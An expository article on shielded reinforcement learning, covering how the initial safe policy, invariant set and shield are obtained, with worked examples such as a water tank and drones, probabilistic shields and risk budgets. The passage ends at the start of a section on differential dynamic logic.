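# Where the initial safe policy comes from in shielded reinforcement learning

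## What a shielded learner must have before its first action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many steps the agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, that earns the most reward in the long run.

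Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one of the first papers on the subject, defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, s_I, A, P, R)$: a finite set $S$ of states, an initial state $s_I$, a finite set $A$ of actions, a function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function $R$. The agent maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight.

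The agent does not know $P$ at the start, so it has to learn what actions do by trying them, which is called exploration. Some actions cause damage the first time the agent tries them. A penalty in the reward function does not prevent this, since the agent learns of the penalty by incurring it.

Shielded reinforcement learning adds a shield, which checks each action before it reaches the environment and allows only those it classes as safe. In preemptive shielding, one of two possible placements, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is easy to implement for learning algorithms that have a "masked" version, which accepts a list of forbidden actions as extra input, but it can be awkward for others. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning among the algorithms with masked versions.

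In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses an action, and the shield executes it if it is safe or substitutes another if it is not. This works with almost any agent, even one that has finished learning, because the agent needs no information about the shield. If the agent proposes action $a$ and the shield executes $b$ instead, a learning agent still needs a reward to record for $a$. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The agent can record a punishment for $a$, and so learn that $a$ is bad without executing it, or it can credit $a$ with the reward that $b$ earned, which gives it no incentive to stop proposing $a$. Under both options the finished policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a different rule, which ties the reward to the action that the shield chose.

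Shielding can also speed up learning. In a demonstration from the same article, an agent flies a delivery drone on a grid while a second drone tries to collide with it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, but the shielded agent never collided and converged in a fraction of the time.

In both placements, the shield must be able to tell which available actions are safe in the initial state, before the agent has any experience.

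### Shield, fallback policy and invariant set

Papers on shielding often conflate the shield, the fallback policy and the invariant set. The shield checks whether the agent's action could take the system outside the invariant set, and rejects it if so. The fallback policy, which many papers call a backup policy, then supplies another action. The invariant set is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while following the fallback policy.

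Papers use the word "shield" for different parts of this arrangement. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020), the shield is the fallback policy, and a separate "safety monitor" does the checking. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), a shield is a function that labels each state-action pair 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, and a separate default policy takes over in states where no action is labeled 1. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield gives a set of allowed actions for each state. This definition includes no default policy, so the replacement for a forbidden action depends on how the programmer has implemented the agent.

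Control engineers call the same machinery a safety filter. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide the filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, an intervention scheme that modifies it, and a fallback policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses the same division. Here, "shield" means the monitor and the intervention scheme together.

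Hsu and colleagues also observe that every safety filter relies on a fallback policy, even if nobody has written one down. For example, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues contain no emergency controller. Their algorithm computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which some policy can avoid all unsafe states whatever the environment does. The shield allows any action that is sure to lead back into that region, so taking any allowed action is a fallback policy, and the winning region is its invariant set.

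An invariant set is usually much smaller than the set of states in which no failure has yet occurred. Hsu and colleagues describe a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A shield that only checked whether the next state was a collision would let the drone reach this state, where no action could prevent the crash.

Finding some invariant set is often easy. A robot at rest in a static environment, touching nothing, stays safe as long as it does not move, so "stand still" is a safe policy and the collision-free resting positions form an invariant set. Hsu and colleagues point out that the difficulty is finding one large enough to be useful in practice. They mention prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge safely onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. An initial safe policy can therefore be useless for the task and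 still work for the shield, though a poor one will leave the agent little room to explore.

### The safety argument

The guarantee rests on a short induction. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. Let $P^\#(s,a)$ be the set of all states to which action $a$ could lead from state $s$. The function $P^\#$ is a worst-case model: it lists possible successors without probabilities, and it must include every successor that the real environment can produce. Let $g$ be the fallback policy and $K$ a set of states such that:

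1. the start state lies in $K$;
2. $K$ contains no state from $U$;
3. for every state $s$ in $K$, the fallback stays inside, so that $P^\#(s, g(s)) \subseteq K$.

Anderson and colleagues call a set with these properties an inductive invariant. In each state $s$, the agent proposes an action $a$. The shield executes $a$ if $P^\#(s,a) \subseteq K$, and otherwise executes $g(s)$.

The system then never leaves $K$. It starts in $K$ by condition 1. Suppose it is in $K$ at step $t$. If the agent's action passes the check, every possible successor is in $K$. If the action fails, the fallback acts instead, and the successor is in $K$ by condition 3. So the system is in $K$ at step $t+1$ and, by induction, at every step. By condition 2, it therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

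The argument holds for any agent, even an untrained neural network that proposes actions at random. The agent may learn quickly, slowly or not at all.

A simplified version of an example from Hsu and colleagues illustrates the rule. A robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall, with $d$ free cells ahead of it and a speed of $v$ cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and then it moves at the new speed. The fallback policy is to brake. Braking from speed $v$ carries the robot $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 0 = v(v-1)/2$ cells further, so $K$ is the set of states with $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. Suppose the robot has five free cells ahead and a speed of two. If the agent proposes to accelerate to three, the move would leave two free cells, but braking from speed three takes three. The new state would lie outside $K$, so the shield brakes instead. If the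 agent proposes to keep its speed at two, the move would leave three free cells and braking would take only one, so the shield allows it.

Some methods define $K$ only implicitly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) uses model predictive shielding, in which the shield simulates the agent's proposed action and then the fallback policy from the resulting state. The shield allows the action only if the simulation shows that the fallback could still keep the system safe. Here $K$ is the set of states from which this test succeeds, and the induction is the same.

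The argument weakens when a designer can guarantee safety only with some probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines an action as safe if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps after taking it is at most some threshold $\varepsilon$. The article describes a small MDP with a threshold of 0.1 over four steps and a risky action that a policy can take once without exceeding the threshold. The shield permits this action at every step, because a cautious continuation would still keep the future risk below 0.1. An agent that takes it every time exceeds the threshold, because the shield ensures only that an acceptable continuation exists at each step, and the total risk can still accumulate.

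Even in its strict form, the induction requires the initial state to lie in $K$. If the robot starts at speed three with two free cells ahead, it has not hit anything yet, but its state is outside $K$. Every action fails the check, and the fallback drives the robot into the wall. A shield with no known pair of $g$ and $K$ cannot protect the robot either, because it has no way to check actions or replace them. The main theorem of Hsu and colleagues therefore applies only to a system whose initial state passes the monitor's test under the fallback policy.

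The condition still applies when the fallback is learned during training. *RECREG* (2026) trains a fallback policy alongside the task policy, and its analysis assumes that every initial state satisfies the safety constraint under the fallback. The fallback only has to be "good enough", in the paper's phrase, from those states, not the safest possible.

### Why the agent cannot start from nothing

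An agent cannot, in general, discover a safe policy for itself, however clever or cautious it is. For example, two environments can start the agent in the same state, with the same observation and the same two actions, left and right. In the first environment left is fatal and right is harmless, while in the second the outcomes are reversed.

If an agent has no prior knowledge, its probability $p$ of going left on its first move is the same in both environments, because it has seen nothing that could tell them apart. It dies on that move with probability $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second, so in at least one of them it dies with probability at least one half. More computing power cannot lower this bound, and tossing a coin only matches it. With $n$ actions and $n$ environments, each with a different single harmless action, the agent must give some action a probability of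 at most $1/n$. In the environment where that action is the harmless one, the agent dies with probability at least $1 - 1/n$.

This argument is old in the theory of general learning agents. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes two environments in which the first output decides whether the agent goes to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. It concludes that no single system can perform well in both environments. It therefore softens the standard and counts the fatal choice as one wrong decision, because nobody should be blamed too much for a choice made with too little information. That standard is reasonable for measuring intelligence but useless for measuring safety. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to standards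 of this type because an agent that has gone to hell still counts as a success if it does as well as anyone can there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) extends the problem beyond the first action. If some means of destroying the agent is always within reach, an agent that keeps exploring enough to become optimal in every possible environment will eventually try it.

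Plaut and colleagues describe three ways around the problem. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone periodically resets it to the start, but this assumption fails for a crashed car. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge. The third approach, which Plaut and colleagues take, is outside help. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment but can ask a mentor what to do, and it asks less and less often as it learns. The mentor seems to serve much the same purpose as a fallback policy, except that the mentor supplies the knowledge during learning. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the two closest earlier results, which do without a mentor, assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the outset, that someone resets it periodically, and that it observes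 the safety costs.

The shield needs a policy that is safe in every environment in $\mathcal{M}$, the set of environments that the designer cannot rule out. The agent does not need to know which of them it is in. No policy is safe in both of the environments above. The designer could obtain one by learning that left is fatal, which removes an environment from $\mathcal{M}$, or by finding a third action that is harmless in both, such as standing still. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed" and explicitly assumes that at least one policy keeps expected cost below the permitted limit, by a fixed margin, under every model of the dynamics that the prior knowledge allows. A limit on expected cost is a weaker requirement than never entering $U$, but it still needs a safe policy at the start.

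### What the designer may have to supply

The induction relies on four ingredients. The first is the set $U$, which comes from a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. Authors often write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "next". The second is the function $P^\#$, which comes from a model of the environment. The model can be an abstraction, which keeps only what matters for safety and allows every behaviour of the real environment, and possibly more. For a delivery drone, it can leave out the temperature and the destination. The third is the fallback policy $g$, and the fourth is evidence that $g$ stays inside $K$, which may be a proof or data.

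Every method requires the designer to supply something before the learner's first action, but the requirements differ. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) compares families of methods by what they need beforehand. Methods that rescue the agent when the risk is high need a recovery policy or a way of resetting the system. Methods that gradually enlarge a safe region need a safe seed set, which is a small set of states assumed safe at the start, along with assumptions such as smoothness. Ordinary shielding needs either a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment or a ready-made filter. The paper's own method estimates the dynamics from data but also needs a seed set.

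Researchers hold four views of where the initial safe policy should come from. The first is that software should compute it from the specification and a model by solving a safety game, a contest between the agent and a hostile environment. Alshiekh and colleagues do this, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recent tool that performs the computation once, before training. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer take the second view, that an expert should use a theorem prover to prove a whole family of controllers safe. Anderson and colleagues take the third, that a designer should build one simple controller by hand, verify it, and let learning improve on it. The fourth is that the policy should come from data, either through a learned model with known error bounds, as in the work of Vignola and colleagues, or as a ready-made cautious policy like the one *Safe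 Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from.

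## Computing the safe policy from a specification and a model

Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and their colleagues propose using software to construct the initial safe policy. The designer specifies what must never happen and supplies a model of what the environment can do, and an algorithm returns every safe action in every state. A requirement such as "the tank must never overflow" is easy to write and check, but a controller that obeys it may have to act long before the water reaches the rim, and the algorithm does that planning.

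### Shield synthesis for digital circuits

The method comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) dealt with circuits too complex to verify. Model checking examines every possible behaviour of a design for violations, so it can fail on a large circuit with too many behaviours to check. Reactive synthesis generates a correct design directly from a specification, but the specification must describe every aspect of the design, and writing it can be as hard as building the circuit.

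Bloem and colleagues left the design unverified and attached a small component, the shield, to its outputs. An algorithm generates the shield from a few critical properties. The shield corrects an output only when the design would otherwise violate one of these properties, so the design keeps as much of its other useful behaviour as possible.

Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may have car sensors, pedestrian buttons and different rules for different times of day, but only three properties matter for safety: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. The tool produced a shield for these properties in a fraction of a second. Bloem and colleagues also planted a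 bug in an existing controller. If the last car left the farm road at one rare moment, the highway got green without both roads first having red. Testing can easily miss such a bug, but a shield for the three properties corrects it without any information about the controller's internals.

The time needed to compute the shield can grow exponentially with the size of the critical properties, but it does not depend on the size of the design. Keeping the shield separate from the design could also simplify certification, because an inspector would only have to examine the shield or the program that generates it.

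A shield for a learning agent has to differ from the hardware shield in two ways. First, it has to handle frequent errors, because an untrained agent makes them constantly. The hardware shield is built for a design that is almost always right. After an error, it may deviate from the design's outputs for at most $k$ steps, and if another error occurs during that time, it enforces only safety and no longer limits its corrections. Second, a shield for a learning agent needs a model of the environment. The traffic light shield works without one because its properties concern only signals that it can read or set. But whether a drone crashes depends on where the wind carries it after the action, which its shield has to predict.

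### From a formula to a set of safe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and added the missing model. Their construction starts from an LTL formula, in which $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". For example, $G(r \lor Xg)$ holds if, at every step, $r$ is true now or $g$ is true one step later.

The formula must express a safety property, meaning that every violation is certain after finitely many steps. For example, "the drone never hits a building" is a safety property, but "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because however long the drone has flown without arriving, it could still arrive later.

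An existing procedure translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the action and an observation at each step and enters an error state when a violation occurs. Its states record the history needed to check the requirement. For example, if a valve must stay open for three seconds, the automaton counts the seconds.

The designer also supplies the abstraction, an automaton that reads the same actions and observations and describes how the environment can respond. The observations can be coarse, such as a water level rounded to the nearest litre. The abstraction can be finite even if the MDP has infinitely many states, and the designer does not need to know the MDP exactly.

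The algorithm then combines the two automata into one by pairing their states. Each pair records how far the specification's counters have advanced and what the environment can currently do. The pairs are the positions of a safety game, in which one player chooses the agent's actions and the other chooses the environment's responses. The agent loses if the specification automaton enters its error state. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game moves to a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. The shield therefore guarantees safety only in environments that conform to the abstraction.

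Solving the game means working backwards from failure. In the notation of the previous section, with $U$ the unsafe states and $P^\#(s,a)$ the possible successors of state $s$ under action $a$, the algorithm builds a growing set of dangerous states:

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : P^\#(s,a) \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a \,\}.$$

The algorithm adds a state to the set if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move to a state already in the set. It stops when a pass adds no states, and the states outside the set form the winning region $W$. In each state $s$ of $W$, the shield allows the actions with $P^\#(s,a) \subseteq W$. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

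*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the passes with a drone on a grid. The drone can fly north or east, and a south-west wind may push it north-east instead. In one cell next to a building, the wind can turn either action into a collision, so the first pass marks that cell as dangerous. Later passes add the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, then three.

### The water tank

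Alshiekh and colleagues work through the construction for a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open and none if it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second in either case. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. Nobody knows in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn how to keep energy use low.

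The specification has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\land\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \to XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
\land\; & G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \to XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open}\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The third part requires the valve to stay closed for at least three steps once it closes, and the fourth sets the same minimum for staying open. The abstraction contains only the limits on the flows. In whole litres, the safe levels run from 1 to 99.

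The dangerous states follow from the worst case. If the valve must stay open for $k$ more seconds, the level could rise by $2k$ litres, with maximum inflow and no outflow, so the state is dangerous if the level is $100 - 2k$ or more. If the valve must stay closed for $k$ more seconds, the level could fall by $k$ litres, so the state is dangerous if the level is $k$ or less.

| Seconds the setting must still last | Dangerous levels, valve open | Dangerous levels, valve closed |
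|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 and above | 1 and below |
| 2 | 96 and above | 2 and below |
| 3 | 94 and above | 3 and below |

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, so the shield forbids it above level 93, since $93 + 3 \times 2 = 99$. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, so the shield forbids it below level 4, since $4 - 3 = 1$. Both limits are tight but sufficient. At level 99 the agent can close the valve, and the level then cannot rise. At level 1 the agent can open the valve, and the level then cannot fall, because at least as much water enters as leaves.

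The algorithm finds the numbers 93 and 4 by solving a game with 602 states, counting all the error states as one and all the paradise states as another. Alshiekh and colleagues' program computed the shield in less than a second. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, both found an optimal policy for the heater with and without the shield, but did so significantly sooner with it.

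### Minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues require minimum interference as well as safety. The shield may forbid an action only if the action could lead to a violation of the specification. Without this requirement, a shield could always keep the valve in one position, which would be useless, or allow only a single cautious routine, which would leave the agent nothing to learn.

They prove that their shield meets this requirement. For any action the shield forbids, they construct an MDP that is consistent with everything the agent has observed so far and gives every response the abstraction allows a positive probability. The forbidden action puts the agent in a losing position, so whatever policy it then follows, some finite sequence of allowed responses leads to a violation. That sequence has a positive probability in this MDP, so a shield that allowed the action would be unsafe in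 an environment the designer has not ruled out.

The result depends on the abstraction. If the designer of the water tank knew only that the inflow was at most 4 litres a second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above level 87, since $87 + 3 \times 4 = 99$. If the real inflow never exceeded 2 litres a second, opening the valve at level 90 would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. Less precise knowledge restricts the agent more, but it does not make the shield unsafe.

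The winning region also supplies the fallback policy, so the designer does not have to build one. Any rule that picks an allowed action in each state is an initial safe policy. When the post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has to replace an action, it uses an "arbitrary but fixed" safe one. For the water tank, one initial safe policy opens the valve when the level falls to 3, closes it when the level rises to 93, and otherwise leaves it as it is. This policy may waste energy, and the learner is meant to improve it.

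The computation also shows whether a safe policy exists. If the initial state is in the winning region, the specification is realizable. Otherwise, no policy can guarantee the specification against everything the model allows, and the designer must weaken the specification or find a more precise model. A designer who fails to build a safe controller by hand does not learn whether the controller was poor or the task is impossible.

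Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in several simulations. In a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In another, a car learned to drive around a block. The program computed each of these shields in two seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change how fast it learned. The conditions were favourable, because the abstractions of the grid worlds were exact and the Seaquest shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. The experiments support the claim that a good model is enough, but they do not test how easily a designer can get one.

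Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for an approximate model as the main downside of their approach. They argue that this need is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state, a shield cannot determine which actions to allow without a model. The impossibility argument in the previous section supports them, but it shows only that some prior knowledge is necessary, and a model is one form of such knowledge.

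Leaving irrelevant features out of the abstraction makes much larger problems manageable. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Researchers have also extended the approach to continuous state spaces, for example by dividing the space into finitely many cells.

### Shields that accept some risk

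The safety game treats an unlikely event the same as a likely one. A sensor that fails once in a million uses can fail at any moment in the game, so the winning region may be empty. Leaving the failure out of the model would be too optimistic. Probabilistic shields instead use the probabilities in the MDP and allow low-risk actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. Its shield compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available. With a factor of one half, for example, it allows actions at most twice as risky as the safest. It therefore always allows the safest action, but if that action carries no risk, it allows only actions without risk. In tests on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots, agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes with the shield.

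*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$ instead. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For a safe state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows $a$ if this risk is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving these equations takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$. The horizon has to be finite because an event with a small probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually. A designer might set $h$ to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

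The guarantee is weaker than that of a safety game in two respects. First, the agent can reach a state in which the shield allows no action. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state where even the safest behaviour fails half the time, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk is 0.05, so a shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows it. In the bad state, every action has a risk of at least 0.5, so the shield blocks them all. The states with an allowed action therefore do not form an invariant set, and the induction from the previous section no longer applies. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem and adds a separate rule for such states. A designer can specify an emergency action, such as braking or landing, or allow only the safest action available.

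The other weakness is that risk accumulates, as the previous section described. In the survey's four-step example, action $A$ is harmless and action $B$ fails with probability 0.1 at each step. The shield allows $B$ every time, and an agent that takes it four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, more than three times the limit of 0.1.

The article considers two alternatives. The first is a shield that forbids $B$ after the agent has taken it once. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of past risks that did no harm. The second is a shield that forbids $B$ entirely. This works here, but in other environments it would block every action even though safe policies exist. The article lets risk accumulate to keep the shield simple, so its approach is unsuitable for a designer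 who needs a limit on the total risk.

### Keeping the total risk below the limit

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 restore the overall limit by keeping an account of risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $q$ to the agent's state, which they call a safety level. It is the largest probability of failure that the agent may still incur. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a level $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state. The shield requires

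$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, \alpha(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. The agent can divide its allowance among the possible futures, but it cannot exceed the total or promise a future safer than any policy can achieve.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with $q = 0.1$. If it takes $B$, the failure state must have level 1, so the condition becomes $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,\alpha \le 0.1$. This forces $\alpha = 0$, and the shield forbids $B$ from then on. If the agent takes $A$ instead, it can carry the whole allowance forward, so it can take $B$ once, at any of the four steps. Taking $B$ uses up the allowance even if it does no harm, because the limit applies to the probability of failure measured from the start, which includes the runs in which $B$ fails.

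Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that depends only on this enlarged state stays within the overall limit, and that, if $\beta$ is exact, the best such policy is as good as the best safe policy for the original problem. They tested the shield with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest environment, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out of the safety model. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, but much more slowly where the safe route was a long detour.

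The method requires the probabilities that matter for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that an agent could estimate $\beta$ by acting in the real environment, but it might violate the limit while doing so unless it already had a safe policy to explore with. Without a model, the agent therefore needs an initial safe policy again. *ProSh* (2025) applies the idea without a model by replacing $\beta$ with a learned estimate of risk. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is a particular concern early in training, and its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a guarantee that holds at a chosen confidence level when the designer does not know the probabilities exactly.

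*RECREG* gives each step $t$ its own risk budget $\varepsilon_t$, with $\sum_t \varepsilon_t \le \varepsilon$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$. This is simpler than tracking a safety level, but a fixed schedule can leave some of the budget unused. If the budget in the four-step example is 0.025 per step, the agent can never take $B$, which has a risk of 0.1. To allow $B$, the schedule would have to reserve the entire budget for one step.

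The strict shield, which comes from a safety game, makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both, whatever bookkeeping it uses.

Their proof needs only five states. A coin toss sends the agent to state 1 or state 2, and each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The probability of failure may not exceed 0.5, so a policy that takes the fatal action only in state 1 is safe, and so is one that takes it only in state 2. A policy that takes it in both always fails. If the agent chooses the fatal action in state 1 and the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the first safe policy. If the shield allows it, it must block the fatal action in state 2, which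 interferes with the second. The correct choice depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, but the shield observes only one outcome.

A shield for probabilistic safety must therefore favour some safe policies over others. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield permits the fatal action only in state 1 and another permits it only in state 2. To build a shield that approaches saturation, they start with one that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's past choices and add each choice, with the history that led to it, if the riskiest policy the enlarged shield allows is still within the limit. The order matters because a risky choice that doesn't help the agent can use up the permitted risk before a useful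 choice is considered.

The same procedure can run during training, but only if the shield changes between episodes. If it changes during an episode, each new shield is safe on its own, but the sequence of shields can still allow an unsafe policy.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on small simulated tasks. The results below are for a drone whose agent ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of a crash. The "fixed tolerance" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield.

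| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Strict, safest actions only | 0.000 | 21% |
| Fixed tolerance at each step | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from past choices before use | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built during training | 0.160 | 54% |

The fixed tolerance shield had no effect here, and the strict shield blocked about four actions in five. The shield built from past choices used the whole allowance and left the agent much freer than the strict shield did. But it needed many recorded choices and about 229 megabytes of additional memory, compared with less than 2 for the strict shield. In most tasks, its permissiveness was near its maximum after 40,000 construction steps. All these shields require the designer to know the MDP completely.

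### How much risk to allow

The threshold also affects what the agent learns. In the second drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building, and the wind has a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell. The horizon is 20 steps, and the thresholds are 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield, and it also earned more than with a threshold of 0. The rewards differed because the drone took different paths. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a small permitted risk, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With no permitted risk, it had to fly all the way around them.

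A strict guarantee can therefore exclude the best route even when the model is correct. In the article's other experiment, described in the previous section, the agent could stay strictly safe by evading the hostile drone and still deliver the package efficiently. In the wind experiment, no risk-free route was as short as the best route. A designer can often find out which case applies by computing the winning region before training.

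### Removing the shield after early training

If a shield is stricter than necessary, a designer might want to use it only while the agent is inexperienced. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in six grid worlds where the agent cannot see the full state. The shield tracks every state the environment could be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. To compute the shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

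The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy toward higher reward. Some agents kept the shield throughout. Others lost it after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually. In the gradual case, the probability that the shield was active at each step fell from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the figures are averages over the six environments.

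| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually worked far better than removing it suddenly. An agent that has always had a shield has never faced the consequences of a forbidden action, so it has little reason to avoid proposing one. When the shield acts only some of the time, the agent occasionally receives the penalty and learns from it, while the shield still protects its other actions. Agents that lost the shield gradually earned almost as much reward as those that kept it.

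The shield helped partly because it led the agents to the reward more often. In one environment, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. An agent that reaches the goal early in training gets a reward to learn from, and what it learns remains useful after the shield is removed.

Even the gradual method led to 27 violations during learning and 5 afterwards, so the table supports a weaker claim than the abstract, which states that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". Carr and colleagues recommend removing the shield when a violation is unfortunate but not critical to safety. A temporary shield could be enough for a delivery robot that may occasionally bump into a crate, but the shield has to stay if even a single violation is unacceptable.

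## Having an expert prove a family of safe controllers

A safety game needs a finite number of states, but a train's position and speed vary continuously, and the train keeps moving between its controller's decisions. A designer can divide the states into cells, but the shield must then allow for the worst state in each cell, which makes it more cautious. The number of cells also grows quickly. Ten kilometres of track in one-metre steps, combined with speeds up to 50 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, already give five million cells, and the resulting table is valid for only one braking rate.

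André Platzer, Nathan Fulton, Jonathan Laurent and their colleagues propose that an expert write formulas for a controller that permits many actions, describe the physics with differential equations, and use a theorem prover to show that every permitted action is safe. Software then extracts the shield from the controller. Because the formulas use symbols for quantities such as a train's braking rate, one proof covers trains with any braking rate. It also covers every controller that keeps to the permitted actions.

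### Hybrid programs and the safety formula

A hybrid system combines discrete decisions by software with continuous motion. Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for proving facts about such systems. It describes a system as a hybrid program, built from these statements:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | Gives $x$ the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | Gives $x$ any real value |
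| $?Q$ | Continues if $Q$ is true and otherwise aborts the run |
| $\alpha ; \beta$ | Runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |
| $x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q$ | Follows the differential equation for any length of time while $Q$ stays true |

Some of these statements leave a choice open. An open choice in the controller gives the learner freedom, while one in the physics represents uncertainty about what the environment will do.

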